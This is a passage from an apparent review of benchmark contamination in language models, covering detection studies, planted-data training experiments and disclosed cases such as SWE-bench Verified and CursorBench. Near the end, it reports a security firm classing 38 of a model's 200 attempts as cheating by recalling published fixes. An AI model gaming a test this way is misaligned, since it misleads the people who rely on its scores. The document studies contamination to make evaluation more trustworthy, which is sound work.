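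ConStat's results differ from those of GSM1k for some models. ConStat's estimate for Mistral 7B has a lower bound of 4.5 points, whereas the model's gap on GSM1k was 2.7 points and could have been chance. Phi-2 had a clear gap on GSM1k but no significant effect in ConStat's test with new items. One possible reason is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote ConStat's new items, while people wrote GSM1k. Another is that ConStat measures inflation relative to the reference models, so it would not detect an increase of 5 points in every model's score from exposure. Dekoninck and colleagues rightly reply that relative scores are enough for choosing between models, but a reader who wants to know how well a model does arithmetic needs the absolute score.

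### Items from before and after the training cutoff

Programming and maths contests publish new problems on known dates, so researchers can obtain fresh items without writing them. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems that three programming sites had published between May 2023 and May 2024, and compared each model's success rate from month to month. DeepSeek's model did much worse on problems that the site LeetCode published after August 2023, just before the model's release. GPT-4o's results fell on problems published from November 2023, around its stated training cutoff, and Codestral, a Mistral model for programming, did worse on problems published after January 2024.

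Scores on newer problems can also fall because contests become harder. Harder problems would lower every model's score from the same date, whereas exposure should end at a different date for each model. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) tested for this difference on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems by looking for a break in each model's results at its own training cutoff and at other models' cutoffs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had a break at their own cutoff (p = 0.023 and p = 0.017), and no model had a break at another model's cutoff. This is better evidence of exposure than a drop in one model's scores, although neither p-value is very small.

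#### Competition mathematics

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, used human contestants' scores to correct for differences in difficulty between years. They compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, the American contest used in the completion tests described earlier, and HMMT, run by Harvard and MIT. If the top 10% of contestants scored higher in 2024 than in 2025, they expected a model at that level to do the same. On AIME, many models' 2024 scores were 10 to 20 points above this expectation, and QwQ-32B-Preview, from the makers of Qwen, was about 40 points above it. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known and so probably less common in training data.

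The AIME sets have only 30 problems a year, so a 10-point excess in one model could be due to chance. Agreement between models adds only limited evidence because they all answered the same problems. If the 2024 problems suited models better than people, every model would look inflated. But chance is unlikely to explain QwQ's 40-point excess, and the contrast with HMMT also suggests exposure.

New contests can also contain problems that resemble existing ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT 2025 problem. Most were easy and had little effect on the results, but such overlaps would raise scores on the supposedly clean set, so the comparison would understate the inflation on older items.

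As models score higher on new tests, comparisons with older tests can reveal less inflation. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025, so it could score at most 5 points higher on an equally hard older contest, even if it had seen that contest's problems in training. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) lists AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026 among the platform's current tests, along with a selection of especially difficult problems from 2025.

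#### Whether a drop over time can be trusted

*Test of Time*, a paper about this use of dates, argues that both a drop in scores over time and the absence of one can mislead. A drop is easier to interpret than a flat or gently sloping line, because the checks with other models and human contestants can rule out at least some explanations other than contamination.

*InteractBench* (2026) tests models on programming problems in which some information is hidden at the start. For six model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, the paper plots the average success rate on all problems released in or after a given year. The curves change gradually, with no sudden drop, which the paper interprets as a sign that no single date drives the scores.

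Averaging scores over all later years can make a real drop look smaller. Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally hard problems for each year from 2020 to 2025, and a model solves 70% of those published through 2024 and 40% of those from 2025.

| Problems included | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 2020 onwards | 65.0% |
| 2021 onwards | 64.0% |
| 2022 onwards | 62.5% |
| 2023 onwards | 60.0% |
| 2024 onwards | 55.0% |
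| 2025 only | 40.0% |

The model's success rate falls by 30 points in a single year, but no step in the curve exceeds 15 points, and most are under 5. If the benchmark stopped at 2024, before the model's cutoff, the curve would be flat even though the model had seen every problem. A problem published after the cutoff may also closely follow an old one, so the model gains from exposure on both sides of the date and shows no drop. A smooth curve can therefore occur when there is no inflation or when inflation affects old and new items alike.

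### Altered items

Researchers can also change old problems instead of finding new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-item test, and ran 25 models on them. For 21 of the models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the range for the altered versions. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B but larger for models such as Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.

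Mirzadeh and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have been trained on the original problems, or they may imitate familiar solutions without being able to reason reliably. The researchers lean towards the second, partly because in another experiment accuracy fell by up to 65% when they added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer.

Different changes to the tank problem test different things. If the tester changes the numbers, a model that recalls the answer "15" will be wrong, but so will a model that makes mistakes with less familiar numbers, so either could explain a drop in scores. If the tester changes only a name, the calculation stays the same, so a drop would point more clearly to memory of the wording. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that new names made much less difference than new numbers. If the tester adds only that the tank was painted five years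 ago, the answer is still 15. A model that had memorised the answer could still get it right, so a large drop on such items is better evidence of fragile reasoning than of leakage.

The paper also stresses how much scores varied between versions of the test, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Chance alone could produce a difference that large. A model that gets 80% right has a standard error of 4 points on a 100-item test, so its best and worst scores on 50 such tests would typically be about 18 points apart.

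*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the main comparison with 20 of the open-weight models, using a statistical method that allowed for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models had a statistically significant change in accuracy. Testing 20 models at the usual 5% level should produce about one false positive, so some of the eight effects are probably real. With only 100 original problems, the study could have missed modest drops in the other 12 models.

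Długosz and colleagues also found that the altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. Once they accounted for number size, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They then varied the format of the prompt to find the cause in each model:

- Phi-2 did as well on the altered problems as on the originals when it could write a program to do the calculation, which suggests that its weakness was arithmetic.
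- Gemma 2B recovered when the prompt had it list the given quantities first, so it probably had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what.
- Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B had a drop only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not fully account for it. The researchers could explain this only by patterns the models had learned in training.

A drop on altered items is therefore a poor measure of score inflation unless the tester has ruled out larger numbers, sensitivity to the prompt and arithmetic errors as causes. The models in the reanalysis all had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and most came out in 2023 or 2024, so these causes may contribute in different proportions in larger and newer models.

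### Measured gaps across models

The table lists results from these studies, newest first. A positive gap means a higher score on the old items. ConStat corrects its figures for difficulty, and the last column gives the lower end of ConStat's estimate.

| Study | Old items | Model | Gap in points | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *InteractBench*, 2026 | Older programming problems | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and others | No sudden drop | Averaging could hide one |
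| *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, 2026 | LiveCodeBench before the cutoff | GPT-4o | Drop at its own cutoff | p = 0.023 |
| | | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Drop at its own cutoff | p = 0.017 |
| Długosz and colleagues, 2026 | 100 GSM8K problems, against altered versions | 20 open-weight models | Significant in 8 | Larger numbers explain 4 |
| Balunovic and colleagues, 2025 | AIME 2024 | Many models | 10 to 20 | 30 problems a year |
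| | AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | About 40 | Too large for chance |
| | HMMT 2024 | Many models | Much smaller than on AIME | 30 problems in 2025 |
| Dekoninck and colleagues, 2024 | GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 8.3 | At least 4.5 |
| | ARC-Challenge | Llama 3 70B | 7.6 | At least 4.6 |
| | HellaSwag | Llama 2 70B Chat | 3.6 | At least 1.6 |
| | HellaSwag | Llama 3 70B | 3.1 | At least 1.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | GSM8K | Phi-2 | 6.3 | z = 3.2 |
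| | GSM8K | GPT-4o | 0.2 | z = 0.2 |

GPT-4o showed no gap between old and new grade-school arithmetic problems, which it solves almost perfectly, but it scored lower on programming problems published after its training cutoff than on earlier ones. A model's inflation on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its inflation on another, and exposure to test items seems to matter most where the model still fails many new ones. The early finding that leading models showed no inflation on GSM8K should not be assumed to hold for harder tests.

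## Experiments that put test items into training on purpose

Comparisons of old and new test items leave some doubt about whether the two sets are equally hard. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding test items to a training corpus themselves, training a model on it and measuring the effect on its score.

### Why planting items identifies cause

The one unknown in the first section's formula for score inflation is how well a model would have done on the exposed items if it had not been trained on them. Some researchers measure this by training a second, otherwise identical model on the same corpus without the test items, then giving both models the same test. Others plant a random selection of items in the corpus and compare the model's accuracy on those with its accuracy on the items they held back. Because the selection is random, easy and hard items are equally likely to be planted.

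Holding items back requires only one training run, but the planted items may also help the model with the others, which would hide part of the effect. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes a design that combines the two approaches. It plants 200 items from the reading benchmark SQuAD, holds back 200 more and trains a clean twin on the same background text in the same order. In terms of accuracy, the estimate would be:

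effect = (planted − held-back items, contaminated model) − (planted − held-back items, clean model)

Suppose the contaminated model gets 70% of the planted items and 58% of the held-back items right, while the clean model gets 57% and 55%. The effect is 12 − 2 = 10 points. The clean model's 2-point gap shows that the planted items happened to be slightly easier. The paper repeats the comparison with five pairs of training runs, because two runs can also differ by chance. Most of the experiments below used only one run per condition and models much smaller than the leading ones.

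### How many copies it takes

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, to training corpora. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on corpora with between 0 and 3,162 complete copies. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter in total, so the copies replaced ordinary web text.

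The researchers measured accuracy, the proportion of problems for which the model's written solution had the right final answer. They also measured loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of the reference solutions, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero.

Accuracy stayed near the baseline up to about 10 replicas and jumped to its ceiling at around 100. Loss was far more sensitive. To put the drop in context, the researchers estimated the lowest loss that any amount of training on clean data could achieve, by fitting this curve:

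L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

C is the computing power used in training and R is the number of replicas of the test set. As C grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches the floor, E(R). The estimated floor was 3.594 for clean data and 0.0347 for 316 replicas. Almost all the models trained with even one replica had a loss below 3.594, which, if the estimate is taken literally, is lower than a model trained on clean data could reach with unlimited computing power.

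That comparison depends on the curve continuing indefinitely, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and they fitted it to only five small models. A loss of 3.594 means the model gives a typical correct token a probability of less than 3%. Much larger models can solve competition problems and are unlikely to predict the solutions so badly. The true minimum loss is probably lower, especially for a corpus with more mathematics. The experiment is still good evidence that one replica reduces the loss of a small model.

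#### Why accuracy lags behind loss

To answer a MATH problem from memory, a model has to reproduce a solution that may be hundreds of tokens long. How reliably it can do this depends partly on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token. The model always takes the most likely token at a temperature of 0 and chooses tokens in proportion to their probabilities at a temperature of 1.

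Suppose a model gives the memorised token a probability of 99% at every step. At temperature 0, it reproduces the whole solution. At temperature 1, its chance of reproducing 100 tokens without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance for 400 tokens is about 2%.

With 316 replicas, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. With 1,000 replicas, the same increase cut overall accuracy by a factor of 40, to the level of the clean models. Temperatures up to 0.56 made little difference.

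Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at the t-th token of a solution as roughly E + A × t^(−α), and distinguish three cases:

- If E is clearly above zero, the model risks a slip at every token, and its chance of finishing falls exponentially with the length of the solution.
- If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the risk shrinks as the model goes on, but too slowly, so it still fails on very long solutions.
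- If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the risk shrinks so fast that the chance of finishing levels off above zero, however long the solution is.

The researchers suggest that a high temperature could help separate memory from ability. But the added randomness can also cause mistakes when a model works a problem out, so an evaluator would need to know how much accuracy a clean model loses at the same temperature.

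#### What the small models could not show

The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers. Accuracy on these versions was between 0% and 0.04% (at most two of 5,000 problems), regardless of the number of replicas, and the clean models did no better. Models this small could hardly do the mathematics, so they had little ability to apply a remembered solution to a reworded problem. Larger models may be able to do this. Fine-tuning experiments with reworded items, covered in a later section, do find gains.

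The threshold of 100 replicas is also specific to this experiment. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 replicas made up 2% of the largest model's training data and about 20% of the smallest model's. A web crawl is very unlikely to contain so much of a single benchmark.

### Dilution and forgetting

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer without reciting anything. They mixed questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA, and inserted them with their correct answers at random places in the training corpus. They inserted some questions 4 times and others up to 144 times, and left 10,000 questions out. The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

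| Parameters | Held-back questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Including four copies of each test question in the training data was enough to raise scores by 6 to 16 points. For the model with 774 million parameters, one copy each of 10,000 questions would make up only about 0.003% of the training data.

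The Chinchilla rule of twenty tokens per parameter is named after the model whose developers proposed it as the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. Developers now usually train for much longer. Llama 3 70B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. Bordt and colleagues found that longer training greatly reduced the effect of contamination. With 12 copies of each test question in the training data, the smallest model gained 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount but had no measurable gain at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

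To test whether the model was forgetting the questions, the researchers planted them all in one early stretch of training and then continued training on fresh text. The gain from the planted questions was still visible after one more Chinchilla-optimal amount of training data, but it was gone after five, even for questions planted 144 times. When the researchers instead continued training on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, part of the effect on loss remained, so new text seems to be important for forgetting.

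One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step. After T steps, the direct contribution of an earlier update has been multiplied by:

w = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

Here γ is the learning rate at each step and λ is the strength of the weight decay. If γ is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, about 5% of the contribution remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot the planted questions faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues infer that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, and OLMo-7B the first 40%. The estimate is rough because they had to assume Llama's weight decay, and it doesn't cover test items that appeared later in training.

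They also ran a direct test on OLMo-7B, adding four copies of each question from four benchmarks partway through its training. This raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of the gain had disappeared. About 2 points of the gain remained on HellaSwag and PIQA.

#### Larger models and the timing of exposure

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested dilution with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They planted the same texts in corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with up to 256 copies of each text. With the larger corpus, the models' memory of a text grew more slowly as the number of copies increased. But with the smaller corpus, a single copy raised accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and the short-answer benchmark PopQA. The larger models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones to remember a text.

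In one experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters did not retain texts that appeared only in the first quarter of its training, and it retained texts from the last quarter better than texts spread over the whole run. Bordt and colleagues found instead that evenly spread copies had the largest effect. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for planted translation tests. It uses BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. In one example, the score peaked at about 70 just after the model was trained on the test items and fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps.

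The studies disagree about whether late or evenly spread exposure is worse, but agree that an early burst does the least harm. Developers usually shuffle pre-training data, so copies of a widely quoted test item are more likely to be spread out than concentrated in an early burst.

### Reconciling one replica with twelve copies

Schaeffer and colleagues found that including one copy of the test data in training lowered a model's loss below the estimated minimum for clean data, whereas Bordt and colleagues found that 12 copies could have no effect on accuracy. These results are compatible because loss can fall without much change in accuracy. In the MATH experiment, accuracy barely changed even with 10 copies.

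The models also received very different doses. A simple measure of dose is the share of the training data that the test set takes up:

dose = copies × tokens in the test set ÷ tokens in training

One copy of the MATH test set is about 0.02% of the 6.9 billion tokens that the largest MATH model trained on. In a run of 27 trillion tokens, it would be about 0.000005%, and a developer would have to include the test set about 3,900 times to reach the same share. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models for longer on fresh text, the advantage from contamination shrank. They used no weight decay, which may have slowed forgetting.

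However, dose does not fully explain the results. The table shows how often each planted item appeared per billion training tokens. The last two rows come from *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025), which repeated the multiple-choice experiment with much more training data.

| Model | Task | Copies | Training tokens | Copies per billion tokens | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
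| 344 million parameters | Write a solution | 10 | 6.9 billion | 1.5 | Near baseline |
| 344 million | Write a solution | 100 | 6.9 billion | 14.5 | Jump to the ceiling |
| 774 million | Choose an answer | 4 | 15.5 billion | 0.26 | 16 points |
| 124 million | Choose an answer | 12 | 37 billion | 0.32 | None measurable |
| 1.5 billion | Choose an answer | 4 | 210 billion | 0.02 | About 1 point |
| 1.5 billion | Choose an answer | 144 | 210 billion | 0.69 | About 19 points |

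The effect of contamination depends heavily on the type of test. In these multiple-choice tests, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability, so a small drop in the loss on the right option can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Writing out a solution requires much stronger memorization. This is probably why 4 copies helped one model choose answers, while 10 copies, at a higher frequency, did not help another write them.

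Model size also matters. The planted questions appeared about equally often per billion training tokens for the models with 774 million and 124 million parameters, but only the larger model's score rose. The smaller one was trained on 15 times as many tokens per parameter. In the OLMo tests, the 7-billion-parameter model had 5.9 times as many parameters as the smaller one and needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same material. If this pattern holds, training tokens per parameter predict forgetting better than corpus size alone. A corpus of 27 trillion tokens would then protect a very large model from contamination less than the tiny dose of test items suggests.

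There is some evidence that single copies leave little trace in longer runs. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tried to identify the items planted in the training data of the Hubble model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. Min-K% Prob and similar methods had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.56 for items planted once, but were almost perfect for items planted 64 or 256 times. None of these experiments involved planting items throughout a run of trillions of tokens, so any conclusion about that scale is an extrapolation.

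### Effects that return after post-training

A score gain from contamination can disappear during pre-training and come back later. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained existing Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on another 25 billion tokens. They put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets into the first 2 billion. Scores rose sharply when the models were trained on the test items, but by the end they had fallen back to about the level of matching models trained without them.

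The researchers then post-trained both sets of models without any test items, some by fine-tuning on the benchmarks' separate training sets and others by reinforcement learning. In nearly every case, the contaminated models moved more than 2 points ahead of the clean ones, and the largest gap was about 4 points. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that the contaminated models had kept the information even though their scores no longer showed it.

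Each of these small gaps is weak evidence on its own. On a test the size of GSM8K, a 2-point difference between two models is only about one standard error, and the researchers did not repeat the training runs to see how much the results varied. But nearly all the gaps pointed in the same direction, which is more convincing. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also did somewhat better on two benchmarks that the researchers had not planted in the training data, so part of the gain may have been a real improvement.

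Schaeffer and colleagues also fine-tuned the small MATH models on the separate MATH training set. This reduced the loss on the test set for models trained on fewer than 10 copies of it but increased the loss for models trained on more. The heavily contaminated models seem to have forgotten some of the solutions they had memorised. In most conditions, they also became better at predicting solutions to altered problems, so models could learn from fine-tuning even when their loss on the original test rose.

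Kocyigit and Yildirim compared the accuracy of contaminated and clean models, while Schaeffer and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the reference solutions. In both studies, post-training changed the effect of earlier exposure to test items, so a developer who finds no score inflation after pre-training should check again after post-training, before publishing a final score.

### Whether labels make contamination worse

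The four-level contamination scale of Xu, Guan and colleagues ranks test questions with labels as more severe than questions alone. The translation experiment by Kocyigit and colleagues directly tests this part of the ranking, with the source text as the question and the reference translation as the label.

The researchers trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They first removed test items that were already in the corpus, then planted 1, 10 or 100 copies of the rest. The tests covered ten language pairs, such as English to German.

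| Planted text | Level on the four-level scale | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | Data | Small and inconsistent |
| Reference translation only | No matching level | Small and inconsistent |
| Both, as separate texts | Label, on a loose reading | More than the translation alone, less than a paired example |
| Both, paired in the test's format | Label | Up to 30 BLEU points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller |

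Kocyigit and colleagues also tested the models on unplanted items from the following year's competition, to check whether the models had become better translators in general. Planting source and target together raised scores by up to 26 BLEU points more on the planted items than on the new ones, so most of the improvement was inflation rather than better translation. When only the source or only the target was planted, scores changed by almost the same amount on both sets.

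This is good evidence that, for exact copies, questions with labels inflate scores more than questions alone. Repeating a paired example generally increased the inflation, but repeating only one side of it did not. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* similarly reports significant gains when small models were trained on benchmark questions together with their answers.

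Training on the label alone had little effect, however, so the harm came mainly from the link between question and answer. A model could partly learn that link even when the question and answer appeared as separate texts, especially if they were in the same training batch. Planting both texts separately raised scores more than planting the translation alone, and the difference was greater for the larger model. Splitting a benchmark's questions and answers into different files therefore offers only limited protection.

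Testing on translation may also overstate how much labels matter. A sentence can be translated well in many ways, but BLEU scores a translation by how closely it matches the wording of the reference, which a model can hardly guess from the source. The ranking did hold with MetricX, which uses a trained model to judge quality. But seeing the label would improve the score much less on a question that a capable model can solve unaided, such as the tank problem.

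The effect of labels also depends on whether the model knows enough about the material to use them. Kocyigit and colleagues added test sets to the training data in Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, languages they had not otherwise deliberately included. Even 100 copies with reference translations did not inflate scores. The Yoruba score was 1.3 BLEU points, compared with 1.4 for the clean model. The experiment did not test the semantic and information levels, so it does not confirm the whole ranking.

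### Paired adapters and invented facts

*LeakScale*, by Divyansh Singh (2026), who was not one of the ConTAM researchers, studied exposure to test items in larger models by adding it after pre-training. The experiment used Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, with 2,048 task families, each containing a programming task and two altered versions of it. Half the tasks were SQL database queries and half were short Python programs.

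Each task has one missing value and shows four candidates. An invented code, which Singh calls a key, determines which candidate is correct. The task doesn't show which value goes with the key, so a model without that information can only guess and should be right 25% of the time.

For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behaviour without altering its original parameters. One adapter learned the links for half the families and the other learned the links for the rest. Every family therefore had an exposed and an unexposed score on the same task, both from models with similar additional training.

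The table shows the gain from exposure in percentage points. The task is worded differently in the reworded version. For the restructured version, Singh renamed the data fields and, for SQL, the tables.

| Model and language | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Gain | Gain when reworded | Gain when restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
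| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

All 12 gains had 95% confidence intervals above zero. This is strong evidence that exposure raised the scores, because each comparison kept the task the same. But Singh trained each adapter only once, so the intervals do not measure how much the gains would vary between training runs.

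The gains are weak evidence of how much contamination typically inflates a score. Because the links were invented, a model could beat chance only if it had seen them in training, whereas a capable model can answer many real benchmark questions it has never seen. Exposure was also very heavy. Each link appeared in two formats, repeated 32 times each, and these examples made up between 8% and 19% of an adapter's training data.

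Singh also chose how strongly each adapter affected the model, from 0.28 to 0.44 of full strength across the four combinations of model and language. A different strength could have produced a larger or smaller gain. The temperature was 1.8 for Gemma on SQL and 0.7 for the other three combinations. These settings may explain part of the differences between rows, so the differences are a poor guide to which model is more vulnerable to contamination.

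The results on reworded tasks need similar caution. Every version kept the same key and correct value, so the model could still use the key to find the value. Similarly, a reworded question about a person's birthplace still contains the person's name. The MATH models had no such key and would have had to match a reworded problem to a whole solution.

Singh describes the result as the effect of a controlled form of post-training, not as the average effect of contamination from the web. Singh and colleagues point out in the ConTAM paper that fine-tuning experiments are easier to run on large models, but show less clearly what happens when test items are scattered through a pre-training corpus.

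## Cases reported in released models

The planted-item experiments show how exposure can raise a score, but mostly in models much smaller than the ones people use. For released models, much of the evidence comes from individual cases that a developer disclosed or an outsider noticed.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a real bug and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a fix. It passes if its fix satisfies tests that it cannot see, some of which check that the bug is gone and others that nothing else has broken. The gold patch is the fix that the project's programmers originally wrote.

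OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers soon used it to advertise new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests were faulty, and leading models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training.

#### How OpenAI probed the models

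OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. To pass one of them, a model had to add a parameter named `edit_only` to the web framework Django, although the task description did not explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and the correct version was 4.1.

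The company then had another of its models, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task.

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the gold patch and the tests.
2. Over 15 turns, it tried different prompts to draw out details of the task, adapting to the earlier replies. It could also write the opening words of the other model's reply.
3. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong".
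4. For the strong cases, a second judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.
5. OpenAI staff reviewed the strong examples that the company published.

The table shows the published example for each model.

| Model | What the prompt contained | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task ID and part of the description | The file, the function and the new condition in the fix |
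| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task ID and a summary of the change | The file, the function, a comment and four lines of code |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The task ID | Details of the description, the new code and its line numbers |

The Gemini example is the most convincing because the prompt contained no information about the bug. Gemini had seen the solution in training, but not necessarily in a copy of the benchmark. The ID consists of the project's name and a number from GitHub, the site that hosts its code, so Gemini may have learned the fix there.

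Claude's example is weaker evidence. The four lines it reproduced are the ones that the fix deleted, so they were already in the project's public code, and any model taking the test is given them. Claude had evidently been trained on that code, but the example does not show that it had memorized the fix.

GPT-5.2's prompt included the hint that a log-in function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". A programmer could guess from this that the fix checks for a missing username. The real fix also checks for a missing password, which was not in the hint, and GPT-5.2 included both checks. OpenAI describes the result as the exact gold patch, but the model put the condition three lines too early, where it would block some valid log-ins, so it seems to have remembered the fix's content better than its position.

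OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence for each model, so the probe shows that the models were exposed to the benchmark but not how extensively. OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Strong cases were much rarer there, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. The comparison is a useful control, because if GPT-5's hints or lenient judges had caused the results on SWE-bench Verified, they should have caused similar results on SWE-Bench Pro.

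#### How much the faulty tests mattered

The evidence on faulty tests is more systematic. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a change that fixed three bugs, but its description covers only one.

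The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score, which had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, was already close to that level. Faulty tests could therefore explain most of the remaining failures without any contamination.

The two problems also interact, because a model that remembers the original fix knows which function name the tests expect and can pass a task that an equally able programmer who hasn't seen the fix would fail. The 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 points on the benchmark. Some of those points may have come from good guesses, and memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks, so the score inflation could be lower or higher than 6.2 points.

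OpenAI concludes that gains on SWE-bench Verified "increasingly reflect" how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. That is plausible, but the company published no comparison of scores with and without exposure. The faulty tests were a stronger reason to retire the benchmark. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially open-source models. However, one of the three models OpenAI reported as contaminated was its own.

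#### SWE-Bench Pro and later models

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) reports that OpenAI had audited the public part of the benchmark and found about 30% of the tasks broken. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that passed 80.3% overall must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have memorized the fixes, but some of the broken tests may also have been too lenient. Ganhotra criticizes OpenAI for not publishing a list of the broken tasks, which would have let others recalculate the scores.

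Developers had already seen signs of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra points to a note beside GPT-5.5's score in April 2026 that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". He also cites a footnote in which Anthropic said its checks on Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. He objects that the companies kept using the scores in their announcements, and wants them to publish a second score for any cleaner subset of the tasks.

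Endor Labs, a software security company, found a similar problem in Claude Fable 5 using its own benchmark, which tests whether models write secure code. It classed 38 of the model's 200 attempts as cheating and attributed almost all of them to the model recalling fixes that the projects had published. If that is right, memory affected nearly a fifth of the tasks. The effect on the score could be smaller, because the model might have solved some of those tasks anyway.

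### Data that developers included by mistake

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the model as the company's first since buying Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Cursor also runs a benchmark called CursorBench. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, CursorBench's tasks come from Cursor's internal use and outside traffic on its product.

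Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier snapshot of its own codebase had accidentally entered the model's training data. It said this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, but called the exact impact "unclear". Cursor left the benchmark out of the announcement's results, removed the snapshot from the training data for future models and began updating CursorBench.

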